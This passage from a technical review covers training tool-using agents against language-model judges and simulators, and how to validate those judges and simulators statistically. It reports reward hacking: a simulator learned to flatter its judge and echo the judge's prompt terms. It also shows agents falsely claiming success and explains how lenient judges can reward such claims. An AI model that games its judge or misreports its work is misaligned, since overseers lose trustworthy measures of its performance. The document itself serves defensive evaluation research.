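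The instruction to be tolerant in CIPO is a separate matter. A judge that follows it is only doing what the developer asked.

A judge may also favour agents from its own model family, perhaps because their style of reasoning is familiar. Developers often use related models as judge and agent. In TRUSTEE, Qwen3-8B judges agents from the Qwen3 family, including one trained from Qwen3-8B itself, and ParaAgent's judge and agent are also both from that family. Neither project measured whether the judge was more lenient towards a related agent than an unrelated one with the same faults.

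In CIPO, a Qwen model judged both a Qwen agent and a Llama agent, which could allow a rough test of whether the judge favoured its own family. If it did, its scores should exceed the results of the Toolathlon programs by more for the Qwen agent than for the Llama agent. Li, Wan and colleagues report the programs' results only as an average of both agents, so the published figures don't allow this comparison. Their second evaluation with GPT-4o, which belongs to neither family, ranked the training methods in the same order. That is only mildly reassuring, because all of those methods used the same two base models and a preference for one family would have affected them equally.

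Even without such a preference, a judge may misunderstand an application in the same way as a related agent. The resulting errors look like favouritism, but hiding the agent's identity would not fix them.

### Vague criteria

A judge can also be lenient because its prompt doesn't define success. The question in most of Advani's prompts, "Did the agent successfully complete the user's task?", leaves the judge to decide which actions were necessary. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) aims to make judges pass fewer failed attempts by optimising the wording of the criteria.

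General criteria don't seem to help. One of Advani's prompts lists five points for the judge to check, including whether the agent executed all required tool calls and whether the results indicate success. With this prompt, the average AUROC of the five judges was within 0.001 of their average with the plain question. The list does not name the required calls, so the judge still has to work them out. It also gives weight to success messages, which many failed attempts contain.

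A judge may do better when asked more specific questions. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had a judge look for named errors, such as an unnecessary call or an invented company rule. When they checked 150 of its assessments by hand, they agreed with 89.3%. For two kinds of error, comparing the agent's calls with a list of expected calls also confirmed more than 89% of the judge's findings.

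The errors were common even in attempts that had passed the benchmark's check of the database. When Cao, Driouich and Thomas stopped counting attempts with such violations as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. An office agent could likewise put the right meeting in the calendar after reading a colleague's private messages, and a program that checks only the final files would still count the attempt as a success.

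This is not a controlled test of vague against specific criteria, because the judge, the trajectories and the kind of error all differ from those in the false-success study. The hand checks also mostly cover errors the judge reported, so they are weaker evidence about the ones it missed. A controlled test would give one judge the same failed trajectories twice, once with the general question and once with a list of the changes the task requires, and count how many it passes each time.

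## Judges given checklists, program checks or access to the application

A judge that knows exactly what a task requires should be harder to fool with a confident closing message. Developers can supply that knowledge as a checklist or a reference solution, combine the judge's verdict with a program's, or let the judge inspect the application. To see how these designs differ, suppose an agent was supposed to e-mail Carol the time of a meeting and reports that it did, but Carol has received nothing.

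### Writing and scoring a checklist

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using agents in simulation with rewards based on checklists. They started from 310,000 synthetic dialogues, in which a user makes one or more requests and an agent answers with tool calls and replies. A program and GPT-5 discarded about nine in ten as faulty. Zhang and colleagues then picked 8,000 of the more complex remaining dialogues for reinforcement learning. For each request, GPT-5 read the recorded solution and wrote a list of yes-or-no questions about it, at an average cost of about ten cents per dialogue.

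Each item states a condition for passing, gives examples of failure and names the part of the record to examine, such as the tool calls or the final reply. It also has a weight, and the weights for one request add up to 1. An item may depend on another, and some are mandatory. If the agent fails a mandatory item, the dialogue ends, because the user's next message is fixed in advance and may no longer make sense.

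During training, a model with 30 billion parameters (3 billion of them active at a time) acts as both simulator and judge. When the agent repeats a recorded tool call exactly, a program replays the recorded response. Otherwise the model invents one. After every step the judge goes through the questions again. An item earns its weight when the answer changes from no to yes, provided that the items it depends on were already satisfied. For a dialogue with $L$ requests, the reward is

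$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c}\,y_{t,c}$$

where $w_{t,c}$ is the weight of item $c$ for request $t$, and $y_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent earned it and 0 otherwise.

The sample checklist in GPT-5's instructions has three items, which fit the e-mail to Carol well. The agent earns 0.3 for making the right call, 0.3 if the tool returns the right result, and 0.4 for telling the user about it in the final reply. The third item depends on the second, so an agent that claims success without making the call earns nothing. If GPT-5 had left out the dependency, the same claim would earn 0.4.

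If the agent makes the call and the simulator confirms a message that a real mail server would have rejected, all three checklist items pass and the reward is 1. Repeated messages are not penalized either, because GPT-5 is instructed not to limit the number of tool calls, so an agent that sends Carol the same e-mail four times gets the full reward.

### What the checklist contributed

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent this way and tested it on τ²-bench, BFCL and ToolSandbox, another benchmark for tools with a stored state. The table gives its scores beside those of the model that served as judge:

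| Test | After SFT | More SFT, on the reinforcement learning dialogues | Reinforcement learning with checklists | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 32.0 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| BFCL, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 20.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |

Further imitation training on the same dialogues helped on only one test, so the gains come mainly from reinforcement learning. The gains also show that an agent can outperform the model that judges it, at least on some tests.

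How much of this is due to the checklists is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues never replaced the checklist with a single overall verdict. They did vary the number of attempts per task (48 worked better than 24) and the point at which the agent receives the reward. When they rewarded individual steps, the agent improved fastest at first, but then its performance collapsed. Training with one reward for the whole dialogue was slower but stable. They attribute the collapse to noise in the judge's answers, which affects the updates more often when every step has its own reward.

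Checklist training can be roughly compared with Simia-RL, which used a single verdict, because both projects trained on the APIGen-MT dialogues. In a separate run on that data, checklist training raised another 8-billion-parameter agent's score on retail tasks from 44.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 54.2%. Simia-RL's reinforcement learning added one point for Qwen3-8B, which started from 51.9%. The larger gain can't be credited to the checklist, because the agents had different starting scores and the projects used different judges, simulators and training settings.

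The argument for yes-or-no items is that they make the judge's answers less random. Suppose a judge wrongly passes an unmet requirement 20% of the time. An attempt that meets none of the requirements then gets an average reward of 0.2, whether the judge gives one verdict or answers five equally weighted questions. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls from 0.40 with one verdict to 0.18 with five questions. A checklist can thus reduce noise while leaving the judge just as lenient on average. Errors with a common cause, such as trust in a false confirmation, don't average out.

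The judge's prompt covers one checklist item at a time, so an attempt with ten steps and five items needs up to 50 judge calls, while Simia-RL needs one. The main training run took 680 hours on 64 graphics processors.

### Comparing an attempt with a reference solution

A developer who has the real application but no tasks for it can use the application to produce tasks with reference solutions. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a language model explores an executable environment and records what happens. Another prompt then turns each recording into a task and extracts the steps that solve it. Before training, an agent replays these steps in the environment, and the system discards tasks whose solutions fail. The judge, Qwen3-235B, later checks whether the agent's attempt contains every essential step of the reference solution or an equivalent one.

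This design would probably catch the false claim about Carol, since the reference includes a call that sends her a message and the attempt doesn't. It is better than a checklist written from a synthetic dialogue because the reference solution has already worked in executable software. That advantage disappears in a simulated office, where a successful rerun shows only that the simulator accepts the steps.

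Zhai and colleagues trained agents with three versions of the judge. With a plain judge, the agent barely improved. General scoring principles helped significantly, and adding the reference solution brought the agent close to the level it reached with human-written training tasks. This comparison is better evidence for detailed criteria than anything in CM2 because it changes only the judge.

Programs computed the final scores. On AppWorld, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.8% before training and 23.2% after training on invented tasks with the reference-based judge. Training on AppWorld's own tasks gave 16.1%. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, training on the benchmark's own tasks gave the higher score, 58.8% compared with 49.0% for invented tasks.

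The judge gives zero to attempts with irrelevant or repeated steps and scores the rest on a continuous scale, with a high range for correct attempts and a low range for incorrect ones. This scale is riskier than it looks because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can turn a small difference within the low range into a strong signal. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail. Seven admit it and get 0.1, while one falsely claims success and gets 0.2. The false claim receives an advantage of +2.65, as much as a single real success among eight attempts. If the judge gave all eight the same score, the agent would learn nothing from the task. CM2 avoids this amplification by leaving out the division, which would reduce the false claim's advantage to about +0.09.

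AgentEvolver's full system adds a second model, Qwen-Max, which labels each step as good or bad. Adding these labels to the outcome score, which also came from a language model, raised the 7-billion-parameter agent from 33.6% to 38.4% on AppWorld's development tasks. With the labels as the only reward, the agent reached 20.2%. Step rewards led to collapse in CM2 but helped here, perhaps because AgentEvolver gave them a weight of only 0.1.

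### Adding a program's verdict

A program can check some things without any stored data. For example, it can search the history for a successful send call to Carol's address, and confident wording from the agent won't change the result. But the program can't tell whether the simulator should have confirmed the call.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the reward that trains the simulator depends heavily on how the developer combines the judge's verdict with the program's. The judge's average mark, multiplied by five, gives a score of at most 25, and the program's verdict, where there is one, counts as 0 or 25. If the reward is a weighted average with 90% on the judge and 10% on the program, passing the program's check adds 2.5 points, while one extra point in the judge's average mark adds 4.5. A prediction that fails the check can therefore get a higher reward than an otherwise equal one that passes,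 if flattering phrases raise its average mark by more than about 0.56.

The same arithmetic would apply to an office agent. If a program found no message to Carol, a weighted average would only reduce the reward, and a high enough score from the judge could make up the difference. A developer could instead set the reward to zero whenever the program's check fails. Errors in the program would then do more damage, and the rule would cover only the requirements for which somebody has written a check.

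The Qwen Team also tried asking the judge two simpler questions. The first was which of two predictions was closer to the real observation, which the judge was shown. Training converged slowly. The second was whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. Training hardly converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions, including some nearly identical to the real output.

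### Letting the judge inspect the application

A judge with access to the mailbox doesn't have to rely on the history. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such access helps. It has 155 tasks and 516 recorded attempts from three areas: web search, files and databases, and office documents (presentations, text documents and spreadsheets). For the last two areas, a program repeats the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the software until it reaches the final state. The judge can then use tools to open files, query tables or look at the screen before giving a verdict. Checking scripts and people supplied the correct labels for these attempts.

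The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Access to the application raised GPT-5 mini's average score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 from reading alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with access, although Shi and colleagues write that their judges with access consistently beat the best reading-only judges.

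F1 is also a poor guide to whether a judge is safe to train against, because lenient judges can score well on it. The published error rates imply that about half of the attempts in most groups were successes, so a judge that passed every attempt would average an F1 of about 67, higher than nine of the thirteen reading-only judges in the test.

The error rates themselves are more useful. The table combines them within each area, weighted by the number of failed or successful attempts, in per cent:

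| Judge | Tasks | False positives, reading only | False positives, with access | False negatives, reading only | False negatives, with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Office documents | 28 | 16 | 53 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Office documents | 26 | 18 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | Files and databases | 44 | 37 | 31 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Files and databases | 58 | 52 | 22 | 8 |

Access mainly helped the judges recognise successful attempts. It reduced false positives much less, and DeepSeek-V3.2 still passed half of the failed file and database attempts. The judges did better on office documents, but there were only 52 failures, so the drop in GPT-5 mini's false positive rate from 28% to 16% amounts to about six attempts. Access would still help training. For GPT-5 mini on office documents, it raises the factor $1-a-b$, which determines how much of the reward for real success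 remains after the judge's errors, from 0.19 to 0.57.

On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 misread what its tools returned in about 56% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in another 37%. Failure to gather evidence was rarely the main problem. One task required moving every file with duplicate content into a separate folder, but the agent left one copy of each behind. The judge found those copies and considered the correct reading of the task, then accepted the agent's interpretation as "defensible and consistent".

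The false claim about Carol should be much easier to catch, since the judge only has to open the outbox and see that the message isn't there. Yet in a comparable case from AJ-Bench, the agent never created a required file and the judge confirmed that it didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was still a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the program extracted the wrong answer. Counting an attempt as failed unless the judge gives a clear final verdict would at least prevent false passes when the judge runs out of tokens.

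Access doesn't help every judge. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since GPT-5 mini did better at medium effort than at high. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of tool use raised its scores, especially on presentations and text documents.

### Why access needs a stored state

In an executable office, the outbox contains whatever the mail program stored, regardless of what anyone wrote about it. The reply to a judge's query $q$ depends on the final state $s_T$, so it can contradict the history. A purely simulated office has no $s_T$. If the judge asks to see the outbox, the simulator $M$ has to write one from the task data $d$ and the history $h$:

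$$o_q \sim M(\cdot \mid d, h, q)$$

The judge already has the history $h$, so it needs no query to see whether the agent made the send call. If the agent made the call and the simulator wrongly confirmed it, a consistent simulator will also list the message in the outbox when queried, which gives the judge a second false confirmation. An inconsistent simulator may omit a message that it confirmed earlier, and the judge could then fail an agent that did everything right. Repeating the actions, as AJ-Bench does, doesn't solve the problem, because a language model may answer the same calls differently the second time.

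The query can still reveal information in $d$. In the meeting example, a judge that opened the simulated calendar might find Bob's lunch break, which Simia-RL leaves out of the judge's prompt. But the developer could avoid the query by putting the task data directly into that prompt.

Storing the changes that a language model predicts gives the judge a fixed record to inspect, but the record may be wrong, and the judge's report would then repeat its errors. In EnvSimBench, leading models got all of the changes right in less than a quarter of the calls that changed anything. Access becomes useful when an ordinary program stores the data, as in environments that a language model has written as code. A developer could then also write a program to check the outcome, so a judge with access is most valuable for requirements that are hard to express in code, such as whether the e-mail to Carol explains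 the change of time politely.

### Higher scores without better work

The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to praise itself to the judge, the clearest case in these projects of a model learning to exploit its judge. It also learned to repeat key terms from the judge's prompt, which raised its scores. The Qwen Team don't report how often it did either. They added program checks, stricter rules for the judge, and a filter that passes only the marked prediction to the judge, so that praise in the model's reasoning has no effect. They report stable training with the combined reward, but they don't test the measures separately, so it is unclear which of them worked or whether they only delayed the problem.

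True performance stalled with AgentEvolver's plain judge. Better criteria and a reference solution removed the stall, at least for the length of the experiment. Zhai and colleagues don't show that the plain judge's scores rose during the stall, so the agent may have exploited the judge, or the scores may have been too noisy to learn from.

CM2's collapse under step rewards is a different problem from exploitation of the judge, which would have kept the judge's score on held-out dialogues high. That score fell. With one reward per dialogue, both the judge's score and the benchmark results improved, so any exploitation was too weak to cancel the gains. The final results can't show whether true success had already begun to level off.

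The arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe give stronger evidence that a score can rise while real performance collapses, but the checker in those experiments was not a language model and contained a deliberate flaw. With ParaAgent, judged success rose on one benchmark while program-checked success fell on another, but the fall could be chance.

None of these experiments tracked exploitation in an agent working with office tools. AgentEvolver came closest, but its AppWorld score combines e-mail with music, shopping and other apps. AJ-Bench used office documents but did not train any agent on its judges' verdicts, so its false-positive rates of 16% and 18% could rise once an agent's reward depends on those verdicts.

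## How to validate the simulator and the judge

A developer can check the simulator and the judge before training, watch them while the agent trains, and test the finished agent on real software. The five steps below follow that order, roughly from least to most expensive. Researchers have published versions of most of them, though often for other kinds of software or other uses of a judge. Steps and details that go beyond reported practice are marked as inference.

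### 1. Replay recorded actions through the simulator

The developer records an agent at work in the real application, gives the simulator the same actions, and compares the replies and the stored data. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentOrch* for a benchmark of 650 company procedures that use services such as Slack, Jira and Google Sheets. They built real and simulated versions of the same 64 tools and replayed recorded calls one at a time in the simulated version. Timestamps and identifiers did not have to match exactly, which avoids the clock problem in EnvSimBench. The replays agreed with the recordings on 97.75% of the measures of what the workflow did and on 99.32% of its side effects.

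Their simulated services appear to be ordinary code, so a language model would probably score lower. The recorded calls also came from correct workflows. On the same benchmark, models that chose one action at a time reached an average accuracy of 46%, so real agents often make calls that such recordings don't contain. A simulator that confirmed every request would also do well on correct calls. The recordings should therefore include many calls that the application refused, such as a direct edit to a PDF in OfficeBench. (This is an inference from how agents fail.)

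The real application and the simulator have to start from the same data. Otherwise the simulator may fail only because a particular user is missing from its data. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, infers from each real recording what data the application must have stored beforehand and loads it into the simulator.

A simulator like the one in Simia-RL stores no data that a developer could compare with the real environment's data. The developer could instead have it respond to a whole recorded sequence of actions, prompt it to list the calendar and the outbox, and compare those lists with the real ones. This would expose earlier changes that the simulator no longer reflects, which a comparison of single replies can miss. No project discussed here reports such a test.

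*Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that reuses recorded replies. If the agent's call means the same as a recorded one, the simulator returns the recorded reply unchanged. If the calls differ in a minor detail, a language model writes a new reply based on the recording. If no similar call was recorded, the agent gets an error. In a byte-by-byte comparison, 78.9% of the replies were identical to real output. This figure measures how often the simulator returned real text, but real text can still be wrong in a new situation. For example, a recorded list of calendar events is out of date once the agent has moved a meeting.

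Replay measures the simulator's error rate per step on the recorded actions, and ruling out even a low error rate takes many steps. By the earlier calculation, a seven-point gain in simulation guarantees some real gain only if the error rate is below 0.35% per step. Showing this with 95% confidence requires at least 855 randomly chosen steps, all of which the simulator must answer correctly. The result holds only for the agent that made the recordings. A trained agent may act differently, so the developer should make new recordings of it on executable software.

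### Why another model's rating is weak evidence

It is much easier to ask a second language model how realistic the simulation looks. Tang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rate 100 trajectories from TRUSTEE on a scale from 1 to 5. The model gave 4.64 for the simulated users, 3.90 for the final rewards and 3.88 for overall fidelity. They conclude that the quality is good enough for training.

Such a rating can reveal contradictions and badly formatted replies, but it mostly measures plausibility. The second model has no access to the real calendar, so if both models assume that calendars reject overlapping meetings, it will rate an invented rejection as realistic. It also can't detect when a reply is correct but the changes that should accompany it were never made. The ratings also have no known link to training results. TRUSTEE's stateful tools got a higher rating than its web services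 but produced a weaker agent.

*SynthTools* (2025) uses a language model judge to filter out faulty tools before agents practise with them. Its tools are invented, so their written descriptions are the only standard they have to meet. This kind of filtering makes less sense for a simulation of an existing office application, because the real application may behave in ways its description leaves out.

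### 2. Test the judge on attempts with known outcomes

The judge's test set needs attempts that a program or a person has already checked. It should contain real successes, failures that the agent admitted, and failures that end in a confident claim of success, as in Advani's balanced set. A developer can make more failures of the last kind by deleting the call that e-mailed Carol, and the reply to that call, from a successful recording and keeping the closing message. Tang and colleagues deliberately broke single tool calls, and Advani rewrote closing messages. Editing whole office trajectories this way goes slightly beyond what either did.

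The results should give the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates separately, because a useless judge can still have high overall agreement. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents' tool use, a judge and a check computed from the trace decided whether tool results supported an answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the check accepted 20.9%, and at those rates they would agree 75.4% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.09. By these figures, the two disagreed on about nine in ten of the answers that at least one of them accepted.

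Suppose the judge catches all of 60 failures. If its true false-positive rate is $a$, the chance of this result is $(1-a)^{60}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$a_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If the judge catches all 60 failures in the test, its false-positive rate is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the bound rises to 7.7%. For other sample sizes, if the judge catches every failure, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of failures, and a bound of 1% requires 299 failures.

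Suppose the agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the judge rejects 7% of those successes. Even if the judge passes only 5% of the failed attempts, about a third of the rewarded attempts will be failures.

The bound assumes that the 60 failures are independent and typical of what the judge will see. Testing the judge on 60 versions of one broken e-mail task gives little evidence about how it handles calendar tasks. If the set contains 30 calendar failures and 30 e-mail failures, the bound for each kind alone is 9.5%.

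A test on real recordings also can't show how the judge handles a simulator's mistakes, because every reply in the recordings is true. To test the two models together, a developer could take recorded attempts in which the application refused a necessary call and replace the refusal with the simulator's reply to the same call. This proposed test would measure how often the judge rewards an attempt after the simulator falsely confirms a call.

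### 3. Correct the measured success rate

Once the judge's error rates are known, the developer can estimate how many attempts really succeeded. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With $\hat{p}$ for the share of attempts that the judge passes, and $a$ and $b$ for its false-positive and false-negative rates, it is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

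It reverses the earlier equation for the expected reward. For a pass rate of 40% and the error rates calculated for TRUSTEE's judge, 0.16 and 0.07, it gives

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{0.40 - 0.16}{1 - 0.16 - 0.07} = \frac{0.24}{0.77} \approx 0.31$$

So about 31% of the attempts succeeded, and nine points of the pass rate came from the judge's errors. If the pass rate is below $a$, the formula gives a negative number, usually because the error rates are wrong for these attempts or the sample is too small.

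Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language model judges and add a confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a GPT-5.4 judge that decides whether two reviews of a scientific paper make the same criticism. The judge's false-positive rate was only 3.2% and its false-negative rate 12.9%. At those rates, the correction hardly changes a measured match rate of 20%, but it lowers a measured rate of 5% to about 2%. An agent's success rate on hard tasks is just as sensitive to false positives.

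The interval has to include the uncertainty in $a$ and $b$. In simplified form, with $n$ judged attempts, $m_0$ known failures and $m_1$ known successes, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{(1-a-b)^2}\left[\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + (1-\hat{\theta})^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \hat{\theta}^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_1}\right]$$

With 1,000 judged attempts and a test set the size of TRUSTEE's (287 failures and 123 successes), the estimate of 31% has a 95% margin of about ±6 points. With only 60 failures and 60 successes in the test set, the margin is nearly ±10 points. Judging more attempts shrinks only the first term, so with TRUSTEE's test set the margin never falls below about ±4 points.

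Lee and colleagues also ask whether it would be better to estimate the success rate directly from the known outcomes. If a program checks 410 attempts by the current agent and 31% succeed, the margin of error is ±4.5 points without any judge. The correction therefore saves little unless the developer can reuse the same test set for many later versions of the agent.

That reuse is safe only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate then remains unbiased even when the agent's success rate changes. Reinforcement learning tends to change those error rates, because it rewards the kinds of failure that the judge passes. Suppose training leaves true success at 31% but changes the agent's failures so that the judge passes 30% of them instead of 16%. The pass rate rises from 40% to about 50%, and the old correction gives 44%, so the developer sees a gain of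 nearly 13 points even though true success hasn't changed.

A correction reused across models can fail badly even when the models are fixed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as judge. The factor $1-a-b$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts and 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49) after one correction was applied to both models. In mathematics, where the judge's quality did not differ clearly between the models, the shared correction still turned a near tie into a deficit of 8.9 points.

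An agent before and after training can differ as much as two separate models, so each version needs its own set of known outcomes. (This application to training is an inference.) With such a set, a developer can use another estimator, which starts from the checked success rate and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{checked}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the true success rate on the checked attempts, $\hat{p}_{\text{checked}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the same attempts, and $\hat{p}$ is its pass rate on the larger unchecked set. When the judge is poor, the weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches $\bar{y}$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds estimators of this kind more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In Fiedler's biology test, this estimator correctly put Gemma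 ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the claim when $1-a-b$ is low.

Every version of the correction removes only the judge's errors. If the 40% pass rate comes from simulated attempts, the corrected 31% is still a success rate in simulation.

### 4. Compare judged and true success during training

Because the judge's error rates can change, the developer should test the agent at regular intervals on a small set of executable tasks. A program checks the final state of each attempt, and the judge reads the same attempt without seeing the program's verdict. Tang and colleagues come close to this by plotting TRUSTEE's gains during training on BFCL, a test with program checks, but their plot doesn't include the judge's verdicts on the same attempts. Comparing the two verdicts is therefore a recommendation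 inferred from several practices.

The plot should have three curves: judged success in simulation, judged success on the executable tasks, and true success on the executable tasks. If the simulator works on copies of the same tasks, the distances between the curves help to locate the problem. For example, suppose the judge passes 70% of attempts in simulation and 55% on the executable tasks, but the program confirms success in only 35% of the attempts on the executable tasks. Of the 35-point difference between judged success in simulation and true success, 15 points are the simulation-to-reality gap as Liu, Chen and colleagues define it, which compares the same measure, here the judge's pass rate, in both settings. The other 20 points come from the judge.

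The division between the simulator and the judge is only approximate. On executable tasks the judge reads true replies, so its tendency to accept a simulator's false confirmations counts towards the simulator's share.

A hundred tasks are enough to detect a large change. If the judge wrongly passes eight attempts and wrongly fails three, its pass rate is 5 points too high, with a margin of about ±6. If it later wrongly passes 22 and wrongly fails two, its pass rate is 20 points too high, with a margin of about ±9. This 15-point increase is clearly more than chance, but an increase from 5 to 10 points could be due to chance.

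When judged success keeps rising but true success does not, the developer should pause the run and read the attempts that the judge wrongly passed. The developer should also add these attempts to the judge's test set, because they show what the current agent has learned to exploit. A developer without executable software can still watch for disagreement between two kinds of reward. *RAISE*, a framework for training company agents in simulation, scores attempts with task-specific checkers and a judge. But checkers that read simulated data will accept the simulator's mistakes.

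The tasks used to choose a checkpoint must stay out of training. They also can't serve as the final test, because the best score among many checkpoints will be partly luck.

### 5. Test the agent on the real applications

The last test uses the applications that the agent will work with, including their permissions and delays. Liu, Huang and colleagues ran model-generated workflows only in their simulated services because running them in live services would have had irreversible side effects. An office would need test accounts whose e-mails don't reach outsiders. The program that checks the result should also look for duplicate and unintended changes, as Liu, Huang and colleagues' program does.

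Test tasks need checking too. In the first round of review for AgentOrch, about 57% of the task descriptions had to be rewritten, and only 38.5% of the generated test situations were usable. Liu, Huang and colleagues repeated the process until everything they kept had passed.

The number of tasks depends on the gain that the test has to detect. Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of tasks before training and 36% after. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% significance level, and the corresponding normal-distribution values are 0.84 and 1.96. If the two versions work on separate random sets of tasks, each set needs

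$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.36 \times 0.64)}{0.06^2} \approx 960$$

Giving both versions the same tasks is more efficient, because only the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't affect the comparison. If these make up a share $D$ of all tasks, the number needed is about $7.85\,D/0.06^2$:

| Solved only after training | Solved only before training | Tasks needed |
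|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 218 |
| 13% | 7% | 436 |
| 18% | 12% | 654 |

A test would reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more if it had 106 tasks, roughly the number in Simia-RL's test, and the shares in the middle row.

Variations of one task provide less information than the same number of separate tasks. AgentOrch has 3,220 test situations from 650 procedures, and Liu, Huang and colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole procedures. If a developer uses five variations of each task, and the differences between the two versions have a correlation of 0.5 within a task, the five variations provide as much information as 1.7 independent tasks. The developer then needs about 262 tasks with five variations each, or some 1,310 attempts per version, instead of 436 separate tasks.

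These numbers are enough to decide whether one trained agent is better than its predecessor. A claim about the training method also needs several training runs.

A test of this size can still miss rare accidents. If the agent sends no confidential file to the wrong person in 436 independent tasks, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. At 1,000 such tasks a day, that would mean seven such accidents a day.
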